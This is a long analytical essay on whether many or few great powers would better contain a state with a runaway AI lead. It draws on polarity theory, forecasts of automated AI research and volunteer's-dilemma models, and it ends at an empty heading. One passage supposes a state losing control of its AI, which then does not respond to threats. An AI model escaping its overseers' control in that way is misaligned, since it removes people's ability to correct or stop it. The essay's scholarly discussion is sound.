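# Whether Many Small Powers or a Few Large Ones Better Contain a State with Runaway AI

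## What it means to contain a state with a runaway AI lead

A state has a runaway lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when its advantage keeps widening because its AI speeds up further AI development. Containing such a state means preventing it from using its lead to control other states, whether by deterring, delaying or defeating it. International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether many small powers or a few large ones more strongly oppose a state seeking dominance. The same disagreement applies to AI, where the United States and China hold most of the advanced capability.

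### How a lead could widen

Technological leads usually shrink, because rivals copy what works and hire the people who know how to do it. AI might be an exception, because AI can do AI research. While human experts do the research, their number and skill limit its pace. Once AI systems do most of it, a better system finds the next improvement sooner, and that improvement makes it a still better researcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp of experts who conclude that after that point any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow, and ever faster, so a small lead would be enough to put the leader out of reach.

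A lead can widen even if the follower does everything the leader does, only later. Suppose the follower is six months behind. At the ordinary pace of research, it lacks six months of progress. If both sides speed up tenfold and the delay stays at six months, the follower lacks what would be five years of progress at the ordinary pace. If the leader speeds up first, the delay grows as well.

Spying, leaks and imitation help other states catch up, but it is unclear whether they can keep pace with a runaway lead. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought that only a large, coordinated effort could stop technology from spreading. Another replied that ideas leak at human speed, so a leader that advances at a hundred times the normal rate does not leak a hundred times faster. That reply assumes the follower has only human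 spies and engineers, but a follower with good AI of its own might copy faster too.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put the dispute into equations. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely their economies use AI (Δz) and in hardware. The technology gap changes at the rate

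dΔx/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz

where φ is the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades, and β is how much a bloc learns from using its AI. Most depends on λ. If λ is negative, imitation closes the gap over time. If λ is positive, the gap feeds its own growth.

Sytsma let λ vary from −0.30 to 0.5. The upper figure comes from a short calculation. Software progress in AI has lately run at about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, a doubling every six months. If automation makes it four times as fast, half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after leaks and imitation, then λ is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53. The one-half share has some empirical support, but the one-quarter share is an assumption, and it is what people disagree about.

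The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the thousands of simulated runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. These shares are not real-world probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw λ evenly from its range. That choice gave roughly five runs in eight a self-reinforcing technology gap from the outset, and those runs produced 96 percent of the extreme outcomes. Almost all the rest came from a slower loop in which the leader spent its extra income on hardware. The simulations are more useful for showing that the same modest head start can fade or explode, depending largely on the sign of λ, which is poorly known.

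### Whether it will happen

The most direct evidence on research automation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the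 evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress at Anthropic was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if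 the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters used several methods, which gave results ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The group's record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

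Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. They disagree with the forecasters on two points. First, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks such as research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the resulting papers. Second, they expect the pace of change outside the laboratory to depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describing it as transformative but not a separate species.

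The two sets of findings on research can both be true. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and AI could double the speed of that work while still failing at open-ended work. The main question is whether the open-ended work soon becomes the bottleneck. The forecasters expect that any such bottleneck will not last long, and the trend since the spring supports their view, though the record is short and comes from a single company.

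Even if they are right, a company's faster progress would not by itself give its country a runaway lead. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would narrow the gap between countries. Lifland and colleagues themselves think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. It is also unclear how far a company's lead would be its government's too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a government can buy what its companies build or form closer ties with them, and that foreign rivals may assume close ties where there are few. A runaway lead for a state is therefore a real possibility within a few years, but it is less likely than fast AI progress itself, because it also requires that the progress stay within the country and that the state can use it.

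### Decisive leads and large ones

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) opens with this definition, which would include a state that could conquer its rivals only one at a time. For questions of containment, it is more useful to require enough superiority to defeat or dominate all other actors combined. The advantage need not be military. The Forethought essay explores whether the leader in AI could outgrow everyone else economically without attacking anyone.

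Under the strict definition, a state with a runaway lead can defeat all the others combined, so they cannot contain it however many there are, even if they ally or merge. The number of powers can matter only before the leading state reaches that point, or if its lead stays large without becoming decisive.

That second case may be the normal one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-made weapons let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which nuclear deterrence fails as well. A cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure might be enough for subnuclear dominance, while a strategic monopoly would take something like sensors that reveal every submarine or missile defences that stop every warhead. The difference depends on whether adversaries keep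 their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will remove it, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to less than it could bear, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

### The same total, more or fewer powers

Ten weak states resist worse than two strong ones simply because they are weaker. To isolate the effect of number, a comparison has to hold the leading state and the total strength of the other states constant, and vary only how many states share that total.

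Suppose the leading state has a strength of 60 and the rest have a combined strength of 100. If the rest form a single power, it outweighs the leader by itself. If two powers hold 50 each, both must act. If ten powers hold 10 each, seven must act together, so three can stay out or change their minds without ruining the effort. Even this toy case gives no simple ranking, because with two powers fewer parties have to agree, while ten can survive a defection. At a strength of 110, the leading state has a decisive advantage and beats any of these arrangements.

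Dividing strength among several states can reduce the total. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on its AI chips and on the quality of the systems that run on them. Unless they pool their chips, ten states with a tenth of the total each may be unable to train a system that one owner of all the chips could train. A fair comparison has to count that loss against the many small powers.

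The number of powers can affect three things, and not necessarily in the same direction.

A large rival may affect how likely a state is to gain a runaway lead. It can pay for its own frontier research and may stay close enough to the leader to prevent a runaway, but it may also provoke the leader into racing harder.

Containment also depends on whether the other states act in time. In Sytsma's model, the follower starts to resist once the leader's income is five times its own. When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, even the strongest policy of denying the leader hardware and slowing its research kept the gap below a hundredfold in only about 12 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached that level. Acting earlier raised this to about 25 percent. When the gap was not self-reinforcing, the original policy worked in 93 percent of such runs. Governments can be slow to act even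 after a warning. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* notes that two years passed between a defector's account of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections.

Acting in time may mean preventive action, taken against a rival now because one expects it to be stronger later. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent depends on this motive. The leading state could try to remove the motive by promising restraint, but Patell and Guest point out that the promise is hard to believe, because a penalty that would deter the state today may look trivial once it has far more power. Its leaders or their aims may also have changed by then.

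The last is whether the other states can resist after the leading state has pulled well ahead. This depends less on speed than on what survives an attack and whether the leader can pick off its opponents one by one. An arrangement that is good at early warning could still be bad at resisting.

Containing a state means influencing a government that has territory, a population and interests, and that can bargain, fear retaliation and change course. If the state has lost control of its AI, other powers instead have to stop a system that may not respond to threats, and the state that built it might well help them.

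### Terms from international relations

Polarity is the number of states strong enough to count as great powers. A world with one great power is unipolar. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union, and Europe before 1914 was multipolar because it had more than two. The count includes the leading state, so if a leader faces two other great powers, there are three poles. A middle power, such as Canada or South Korea today, has real economic or military weight but cannot match the strongest states alone.

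States that face a threatening power have several options. Balancing means arming or allying against it, as France and Russia did against Germany in the 1890s. Bandwagoning means siding with it, as Bulgaria did when it joined the Axis in March 1941, when Germany wanted to move troops through the country to attack Greece. Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose it. A standard example is the late 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that others would do most to stop Germany.

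Under collective security, all members promise to act together against any aggressor, including one of their own. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, was based on such a promise. An ordinary alliance is usually directed at a particular enemy.

The offence-defence balance is how easy or effective attack is compared with defence, given technology and geography. On the Western Front in 1915, trenches, barbed wire and machine guns favoured the defender, and attackers lost enormous numbers of men to gain very little ground.

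## What theories of polarity predict

Scholars of international relations developed theories of polarity mainly to explain why great powers go to war with each other. Containing one great power is a different outcome, and it can happen with or without war. A coalition can contain the strongest state by defeating it in a long war, as Napoleon's enemies did, and there can be peace without containment if every state gives in to the strongest. More wars among many powers could therefore help or hurt containment, depending on who fights whom.

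The word "stability" blurs the difference throughout this literature. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, used it for four things at once: the system keeps its essential features, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and no large-scale war breaks out. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist on the opposite side, at first used it to mean both durability and peace. He later dropped peace from the definition and called the earlier version a mistake, as Monteiro recounts in *Unrest Assured*. Containment matches Deutsch and Singer's second condition, that no nation becomes dominant. It is also close to Waltz's later meaning, because a system of two great powers ends when one overwhelms the other.

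States do not always balance against a dominant state, and their attempts may fail. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* reviews four books on the subject and concludes that an even balance is not the normal condition of world politics. It separates why states try to balance from whether a balance results, and a theory of containment has to explain both.

### The case for many powers

Deutsch and Singer, then at Yale and Michigan, gave a more exact form to an old belief among diplomats that a larger number of great powers makes war less likely. Their argument has four premises:

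1. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the opportunities for dealings between states grow much faster than the number of states.
2. With more partners, a state that quarrels with another over one matter will often share an interest with it, or with its friends, over something else. These cross-cutting ties keep quarrels from piling up along a single line.
3. A government's attention is limited. If it divides its attention evenly, each of the other states gets a share of 1/(n − 1).
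4. A quarrel cannot grow into a war unless it gets some minimum share of attention.

According to one argument, wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rises. Haas (1970) calls this the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis and describes it as one of the most elaborate in the debate.

| Great powers, including the leading state | All pairs | Pairs that include the leading state | Pairs among the others | Average share of attention for each rival |
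|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 11% |

If a quarrel needs a fifth of a government's attention before it can lead to war, the average rival gets enough attention in a system of five powers (a quarter) but not in a system of ten (a ninth).

Divided attention makes containment harder, because governments have to attend to the leading state before they will arm or ally against it. In a world of ten powers, each of the others has eight rivals to think about besides the leader. They can shift their attention to the most frightening one, but how much a slow shift matters depends on how fast the leader grows. Suppose the leader starts with a strength of 30 against a combined 100 for everyone else, and only the leader grows. If its strength doubles every ten years, it overtakes the rest after about 17 years, and a year of distraction hardly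 matters. If its strength doubles every six months, it overtakes them in a little over ten months, so a year of distraction decides the outcome.

The leading state also has to divide its attention, which is the best reason to think Deutsch and Singer's argument might still favour many powers. A government with nine rivals has to watch and negotiate with all nine. But AI could reduce the demand on the leader's attention, since much of this work is reading, translating and analysing. The other states would also have AI, but theirs is assumed to be worse, so dealing with many states may burden them more than the leader.

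Cross-cutting ties can also either help or hinder a coalition. In a world of ten powers, 36 of the 45 pairs leave out the leading state. Each of those relationships could help a coalition form, or could contain a dispute that the leader can exploit. States may also have ties to the leader that they do not want to lose. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) gives the example of Brazil, which sought closer relations with China while keeping its partnerships with the United States, the European Union and Russia. Its finance minister said the country was "too big to be choosing partners". *Assumption Testing* predicts that American attempts to build large coalitions against China will fail for this kind of reason in a more multipolar world. It presents this as little cause for concern, on the grounds that rigid blocs make direct conflict more likely, but such failures would be a problem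 for anyone who wants a broad coalition against a leading state.

In Deutsch and Singer's model, even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run. They cite the fall in the number of Italian city states from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten in 1527. But they judged tight bipolar systems to be much less stable in both the short and the long run, and hoped that a more multipolar 1960s would allow time for something better to develop.

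They also said in a footnote that their argument leaves out any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. A runaway AI lead would probably bring such a change. Their conclusion about war may still be right for ordinary times, but it gives little support to the idea that many powers would contain a state whose weapons improve every few months.

### The case for two

Waltz started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that two great powers balance each other more reliably than several do, and with fewer miscalculations. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) lays out his reasoning. When there are only two great powers, each knows that the other is the main danger, and neither can leave the other to a third state, because no third state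 is strong enough. Each draws its strength from its own economy and armed forces, so it can survive the loss of an ally and need not follow a reckless one into war. Each also has only one serious rival to assess.

Waltz (2000) wrote that as the number of powers grows, uncertainty about their relative strength multiplies, and it becomes hard to judge how strong a coalition is and whether it will hold together.

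Clear responsibility is the part of this argument that carries over best to AI. If either the United States or China began to pull ahead, the other would not expect Brazil or France to deal with it. It could act without first negotiating a treaty or persuading partners. When the leader may need only ten months to overtake everyone, saving a few months of diplomacy could matter more than having a larger coalition that forms too late.

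Waltz also thought two superpowers tend to overreact to each other's moves in unimportant places. Christensen and Snyder think his theory implies restraint in such places, since minor allies add little to a superpower's strength. They attribute the Cold War's excesses to domestic politics and mistaken ideas. Overreaction is wasteful against a rival that grows slowly, but a habit of reacting early might help against one whose small gains build on each other, although it would raise the risk of a war over a false alarm.

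Waltz's argument that two great powers can rely on their own arms instead of allies applies less well to AI, because it depends on the powers being roughly equal, and a runaway lead ends that equality. During the Cold War, a superpower that fell behind could build more missiles, and it did not need to match its rival exactly as long as enough of its missiles would survive an attack. In AI research, more effort may not close the gap if the leader's advantage helps it advance faster, as in the worst of Sytsma's simulations. The follower would then need an alternative to matching the leader, such as nuclear retaliation, sabotage or help from other states.

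Having a single rival also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its strength. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show how quickly an AI company's internal models are improving. With only two great powers, containment depends entirely on the government of the one that isn't leading. If that government misjudges the leader's progress, no third power of similar weight can act on a better estimate. It might also strike a deal with the leader or suffer a political crisis at the wrong moment.

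### Dragged into war, or leaving it to others

Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to two opposite mistakes. States may bind themselves so tightly to an ally that they follow it into any war, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging, or they may pass the buck, leaving other states to confront a threat. Waltz used the first mistake to explain the First World War and the second to explain the failure to stop Hitler. Christensen and Snyder objected that a theory that can explain both a policy and its opposite explains neither. To use the theory, policymakers would need to know which mistake to expect.

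They solved this by adding one variable: whether governments believe that attack or defence has the advantage. If governments believe attack is easy, they expect an ally to fall quickly without immediate help, leaving them exposed. So they promise help without conditions and fight from the first day. If they believe defence is strong, they expect the ally to hold out by itself and the attacker to end the war exhausted, even if it wins. Waiting then looks safe and lets them keep their own strength. With only two great powers, neither mistake should occur, whatever governments believe about attack and defence.

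Germany's war plan in 1914 was to defeat France quickly and then fight Russia. The French overrated the advantages of attacking and thought they needed Russian help. After Russia gave them only lukewarm support in the 1911 crisis over Morocco, they set out to tighten the alliance, whatever it took. Some French officials even thought it desirable for a war to begin in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part. When the war came, Russia sent its army into East Prussia too early, to draw German troops away from France.

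In 1938 and 1939 largely the same powers faced Germany again. This time their leaders remembered the trenches, expected conquest to be slow and passed the buck, each leaving it to others to stop Germany. After Hitler occupied the Rhineland in 1936, France's foreign minister had already told the British prime minister that this was an opportunity for Britain to take the lead.

On both occasions governments were almost exactly wrong about the military facts. Defence was strong in 1914, and attack had become much easier by the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder suggest that people judged by the last major war, or that armies free of civilian control exaggerated the benefits of attacking.

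They also considered other reasons for the change. They argue that distrust between democratic France and the communist Soviet Union is not enough to explain it, because republican France had managed to ally with the Tsar. The lack of a Soviet border with Germany is not enough either, because Stalin had such a border after September 1939 and still stood aside. They are less sure whether governments avoided tight alliances in the 1930s because they blamed such alliances for the war in 1914. They found little evidence of this but had not looked very hard. The theory also has only two main cases, and its fit with them is weak confirmation because they suggested the theory.

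Replying to a critic in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder later narrowed their claim, saying they had tried to explain only why these wars spread across the whole continent, not why wars begin. That makes the theory more useful for containment, where the main uncertainty is which states will join in.

Whether chain-ganging or buck-passing is the worse mistake also depends on the goal. Chain-ganging is disastrous when the goal is to prevent a world war, but allies who join at once help contain a leading state, as long as they are all fighting the leader and not pulled into a quarrel elsewhere. Buck-passing is the greater danger to containment because it lets the leader deal with its opponents one at a time.

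Governments' beliefs about AI would then matter as much as what AI can do. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armies, as Kapoor and colleagues do, will see little harm in letting others go first. One that expects something like the AI Futures Project's forecasts has reason to commit early. If people really do judge by the last war, most governments will start by judging AI from a time when it made only a modest military difference.

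In the 1930s, one reason for bystanders to wait was that they could hope Germany would wear itself out. That reason fails against a state with a runaway lead. A state that doubles its strength every six months comes out of a six-month war stronger than it went in, unless its opponents destroy half of what it has, for instance by wrecking its data centres or cutting off its supply of chips.

Geography may also matter less against a state with runaway AI. Christensen and Snyder based their predictions on Europe's "checkerboard", where rivals share borders and an enemy's other neighbour makes a natural ally. Cyberattacks do not have to cross a neighbour's territory to reach their target, so fewer states could regard a neighbour as a buffer.

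In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey applies the theory to America's allies in Asia. He thinks that rivalry between the United States and China will make it harder for these allies to avoid choosing sides. He judges defence to be stronger than attack in the region, so he expects them to pass the buck in a conflict more often than they follow an ally into it. Richey derives this prediction from the theory rather than testing it, and it would change if AI made attack easier.

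### Three great powers

Most theorists distinguish between one, two and many great powers, but three may be a special case, and some think the world has three now. The Stimson Center reports serious arguments that the world is still unipolar, that it has become bipolar and that it is turning multipolar. It favours "unbalanced multipolarity", in which a few states are clearly ahead of several other substantial powers. Three studies also disagree about 1919, classifying it as unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar. Russia counts as a great power alongside the United States and China if the measure is military strength and nuclear forces, but not if it is frontier AI.

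Randall Schweller argued in a 1998 book that a world with three equal powers is especially dangerous, because any two can combine to destroy the third, which has no other possible ally. If the three are unequal, however, the two weaker ones have a strong interest in uniting against the strongest. Suppose A has a strength of 9, B has 6 and C has 3, and the winners of a war divide the loser's strength roughly in proportion to their own. If C joins A against B, A ends up with about 13 and C with about 5. If C joins B against A, B ends up with 12 and C with 6. C gains more by opposing A, and its partner is less dominant afterward.

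This leaves out the chance of losing. B and C have a combined strength of 9, the same as A, so they would have about an even chance of beating it, while A and C together would outweigh B by two to one. If C opposes A and ends up with 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, its average is 3, which is less than the 5 it could get by siding with A. C might still prefer to oppose A, because a state with a strength of 5 would not be safe next to one with 13. But A's growth quickly weakens the case for opposing it. If A doubles its strength every six months, it has about 10.1 after one month, more than B and C combined. The weakest power is therefore more tempted to bandwagon the longer the others negotiate.

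The political scientist Dylan Motin recently tested ideas of this kind on three historical systems with three powers each. Such systems are rare, so his cases are old: Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire in the third century BC; China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD; and the three states that divided China between 535 and 577. Motin counted "central wars", meaning large wars among most of the great powers that could threaten the survival of at least one. He found nine in 174 years, or one every 19 years, compared with one every 39 years in systems with many powers and one every 35 years in systems with two.

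The two weaker states tended to work together against the strongest. Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms for most of the period and fought Egypt together at least once. In China, Wei had about 35 million people, while Shu and Wu had about 15 million combined. Shu and Wu were allies from the 220s, and Wei could not conquer either of them for about forty years. The Yangzi river, the mountains around Shu and repeated turmoil at Wei's court did much to protect them. In the sixth century the two weaker states never allied openly, though they fought the strongest more often than each other.

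This is only partly encouraging as evidence on containment. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu tried to help Shu with diversionary attacks. When these failed, Wu rushed to seize part of its ally's territory before Wei could. Wu itself fell in 280. Motin found the same rush for territory in all three systems whenever a great power seemed about to collapse, and it tends to strengthen whichever power is already ahead.

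Motin also found that the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, while the weakest started none. He argues that the runner-up wants to eliminate the leader and take its place. In 577 Northern Zhou, the second power, conquered the stronger Northern Qi. This made the other states no safer, because the dynasty that took over from Zhou soon conquered the rest of China.

Motin chose these cases because they differ in almost everything except the number of powers, so any pattern they share should come from that number. But all three were also fragments of a broken empire whose rulers hoped to reunite it, which could explain much of the fighting. The count of wars is partly a matter of judgement too, since Motin accepts that the whole Three Kingdoms period could be counted as a single war. The cases make it plausible that two weaker powers will unite against a stronger one, and that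 they can hold it off for decades if terrain favours the defender. They provide little evidence of how long such an alliance would last against a rival that grows stronger in months.

### A lead too large to balance

The theories so far assume that the other states have a reasonable chance of matching the strongest, alone or together. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth considered a case where they do not, the United States after the Soviet collapse. He argued that no other state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would take steps that might make it an enemy. Balancing against it was impractical, which gave weaker states reason to side with it. The United States also had the means and the motive to settle quarrels among the rest. Wohlforth concluded that the arrangement would be both peaceful and durable.

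If he is right, a growing lead at first gives other states more reason to resist, but beyond some point it gives them less, because resistance looks hopeless. A leader whose strength doubles every six months could pass that point before a large coalition had agreed on its terms. This favours whichever arrangement acts sooner, which on Waltz's argument is a single large rival. But states may give up less readily than the American case suggests. Few of them expected the United States to conquer them, and a state that does expect conquest has less to lose by fighting.

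Monteiro accepts that a sole great power has no other great power to fight, but he argues that unipolarity still produces wars. With two or more great powers, a small state in trouble can usually find a powerful sponsor, and its dispute becomes part of the larger rivalry. Under unipolarity, no such sponsor exists. Some small states still prefer to resist the sole great power. Because they cannot be sure what it intends, they may arm themselves or test how much it will tolerate, and it then goes to war with them.

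Monteiro's figures show great powers at war in 18 percent of their years between 1816 and 1945, when there were several of them, and in 16 percent between 1946 and 1989, when there were two. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent, when it was the only one. Eleven of those 13 years belong to the overlapping wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the figure may reflect American policy after the attacks of September 2001 as much as unipolarity. Monteiro considers the period too short to test theories about structure.

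These wars also show that resisting a state does not necessarily contain it. Afghanistan and Iraq both opposed the strongest state, and it overthrew both governments. The leading state may still get its way even if it often has to fight.

Monteiro's distinction between two kinds of weaker state, minor and major powers, is more useful here. Minor powers cannot deter the leading state. Major powers cannot match its global reach, but each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He counts every nuclear-armed state other than the United States as a major power, including North Korea. Such a state does not need to join a coalition or catch up with the leader. This is limited containment, because it keeps the leader from controlling that country but does not protect its neighbours.

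Monteiro treats the gap between the leader and these major powers as fixed. He says his theory would no longer apply if the leader could control how all other states behave abroad. His account therefore fits a lead that stays very large without becoming decisive.

Within that period, several small nuclear powers might obstruct a leader more than one large one would, because the leader would have to disarm or intimidate each of them. However, *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasts the traditional view that a world of many powers is safer with the view, common among arms control specialists, that every additional independent nuclear power threatens stability. Dividing the same number of warheads among more states also leaves each with a smaller force that is easier to destroy. A technology that could find submarines would expose nine small fleets as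 well as one large one, and each small fleet would have fewer submarines to lose.

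## Mathematical models of joint action by few or many states

Adding participants makes some of the tasks involved in containing a leading state easier and others harder. A long war takes the combined strength of many armies, one competent state might be able to sabotage a data centre by itself, and a single seller can ruin an embargo on chips. Simple models can roughly estimate how much the number of participants matters for each task.

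Economists would call containment a public good, because states benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed the available amount of a public good to be the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer compared this with two other rules:

- Summation: the total is what counts, as in a joint war or an embargo where each participant adds some pressure.
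- Best shot: only the largest contribution counts, as when one state halts the leader's programme and makes all other attempts unnecessary.
- Weakest link: only the smallest contribution counts, as with a supply ban that any member can break.

People tend to contribute too little to public goods. Hirshleifer found that this problem is worse under the best-shot rule, where everyone can hope that someone else will do the job. It is milder under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for a member who shirks, so each member has more reason to do its part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) later confirmed this pattern in experiments.

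### When one state is enough

Suppose any state could halt the leader's programme alone, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of doing so. The probability that at least one of n states acts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.36 for two states and 0.89 for ten.

This comparison overstates the ten small states' chances. If they divide the same total strength as the two large powers, each is a fifth the size of a large power and may lack the necessary spies or weapons. Ten small states do better than two large ones only if each has more than about a 4.4 percent chance of acting successfully, since five states at 4.4 percent together have the same chance as one large state at 20 percent. Small states could easily exceed 4.4 percent if sabotage takes only a clever piece of software, but perhaps not if it takes long-range missiles.

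Governments also read the same forecasts and share intelligence, so their decisions aren't independent and they may all make the same mistake. If they make a single shared decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the probability that at least one acts falls to 0.55 for ten states and 0.28 for two. More states also mean more false alarms. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of attacking a harmless programme by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack is 4 percent with two states and 18 percent with ten.

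The larger problem is that a government's willingness to act depends on who else might act. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this as a game. Each of n players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to give up an amount c. If at least one does, everyone receives a larger benefit b. If nobody does, nobody gets anything. A player should therefore give up c only if no one else will.

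Kopányi-Peuker (2018) explains in *Yes, I'll do it* that the game has n stable outcomes in which exactly one player acts. But identical players who cannot talk have no way to choose which one. The only stable solution that treats them all alike is for each to act with the same probability.

Let q be the probability that a player stays out. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who stays out gets b unless all the n − 1 others stay out too, so its expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Players will choose at random only if the two options have equal expected payoffs, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is therefore qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

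*The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the game to animals that warn each other about predators. With a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 1, the probability that nobody gives the alarm is 0.09 in a group of two, 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.29 in a group of fifty. The table compares this with the simpler case in which every state acts with a fixed probability.

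| Number of states | Chance that someone acts, if each has a fixed chance of 0.2 | Chance that each state acts in Diekmann's game | Chance that someone acts in Diekmann's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 50 | more than 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

If each state has a fixed chance of acting, adding states makes it more likely that at least one will act. In Diekmann's game, adding states makes this less likely, because each state becomes less willing to act and this outweighs the extra opportunities. For a state to be undecided, the chance that all the others stay out must be exactly 0.3, however many there are. The whole group fails only if that state stays out too, so the chance of failure is 0.3 times the chance that it stays out. With two states, that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With ten, it is 0.3 × 0.87, or about 0.26. The chance of failure approaches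 0.3 as more states are added but never exceeds it, so most of the increase has already happened by the time there are ten.

Which model fits better depends on why governments act. A government that fears the leader enough to strike regardless of what others do has something close to a fixed chance of acting, while one that leaves the job to others, as Britain and France did in the 1930s, is closer to Diekmann's player. A real group probably contains both kinds. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, argue that large groups can escape the dilemma if a significant minority would rather do the job themselves than leave it to someone else. Suppose each state has a 20 percent chance of being this eager, and the rest calculate as Diekmann assumed. With ten states, the calculating ones all stay out, but someone still acts with probability 0.89, compared with 0.91 for two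 states. A few eager states could almost remove the disadvantage of large numbers.

The dilemma is also less severe if players can communicate or if they differ. Diekmann found a definite answer to how a rational player should act only when the players could communicate freely, which governments usually can. Archetti notes that if some players lose less by volunteering than others, the one who loses least volunteers first. This suggests that an uneven group with one obvious candidate may work better than a group of equals. In most of Kopányi-Peuker's laboratory groups, people also volunteered more often than the formula predicts.

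Volunteers may also lower each other's costs. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) set the benefit at 1 and the cost to a lone volunteer at c, and assume that if k players volunteer, each bears a cost of cᵏ. If c is 0.3, two volunteers would bear only 0.09 each. The chance that nobody acts is then about 1 percent for two players and 2 percent for ten, but at low enough costs larger groups succeed more often. Joint sabotage could work like this if the leader found it harder to punish ten attackers than one. However, the model assumes very large cost reductions, and there would be none if the leader could retaliate against everyone at once.

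All these comparisons keep c/b the same for small and large states, which may be wrong. If the benefit to a state is proportional to its size but sabotage costs the same for everyone, dividing two powers into ten raises c/b from 0.3 to 1.5. No small state would then act, even if it knew that nobody else would. But if the leader threatens to conquer everyone, a small state may value its independence as highly as a large one does.

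### When any member can break a ban

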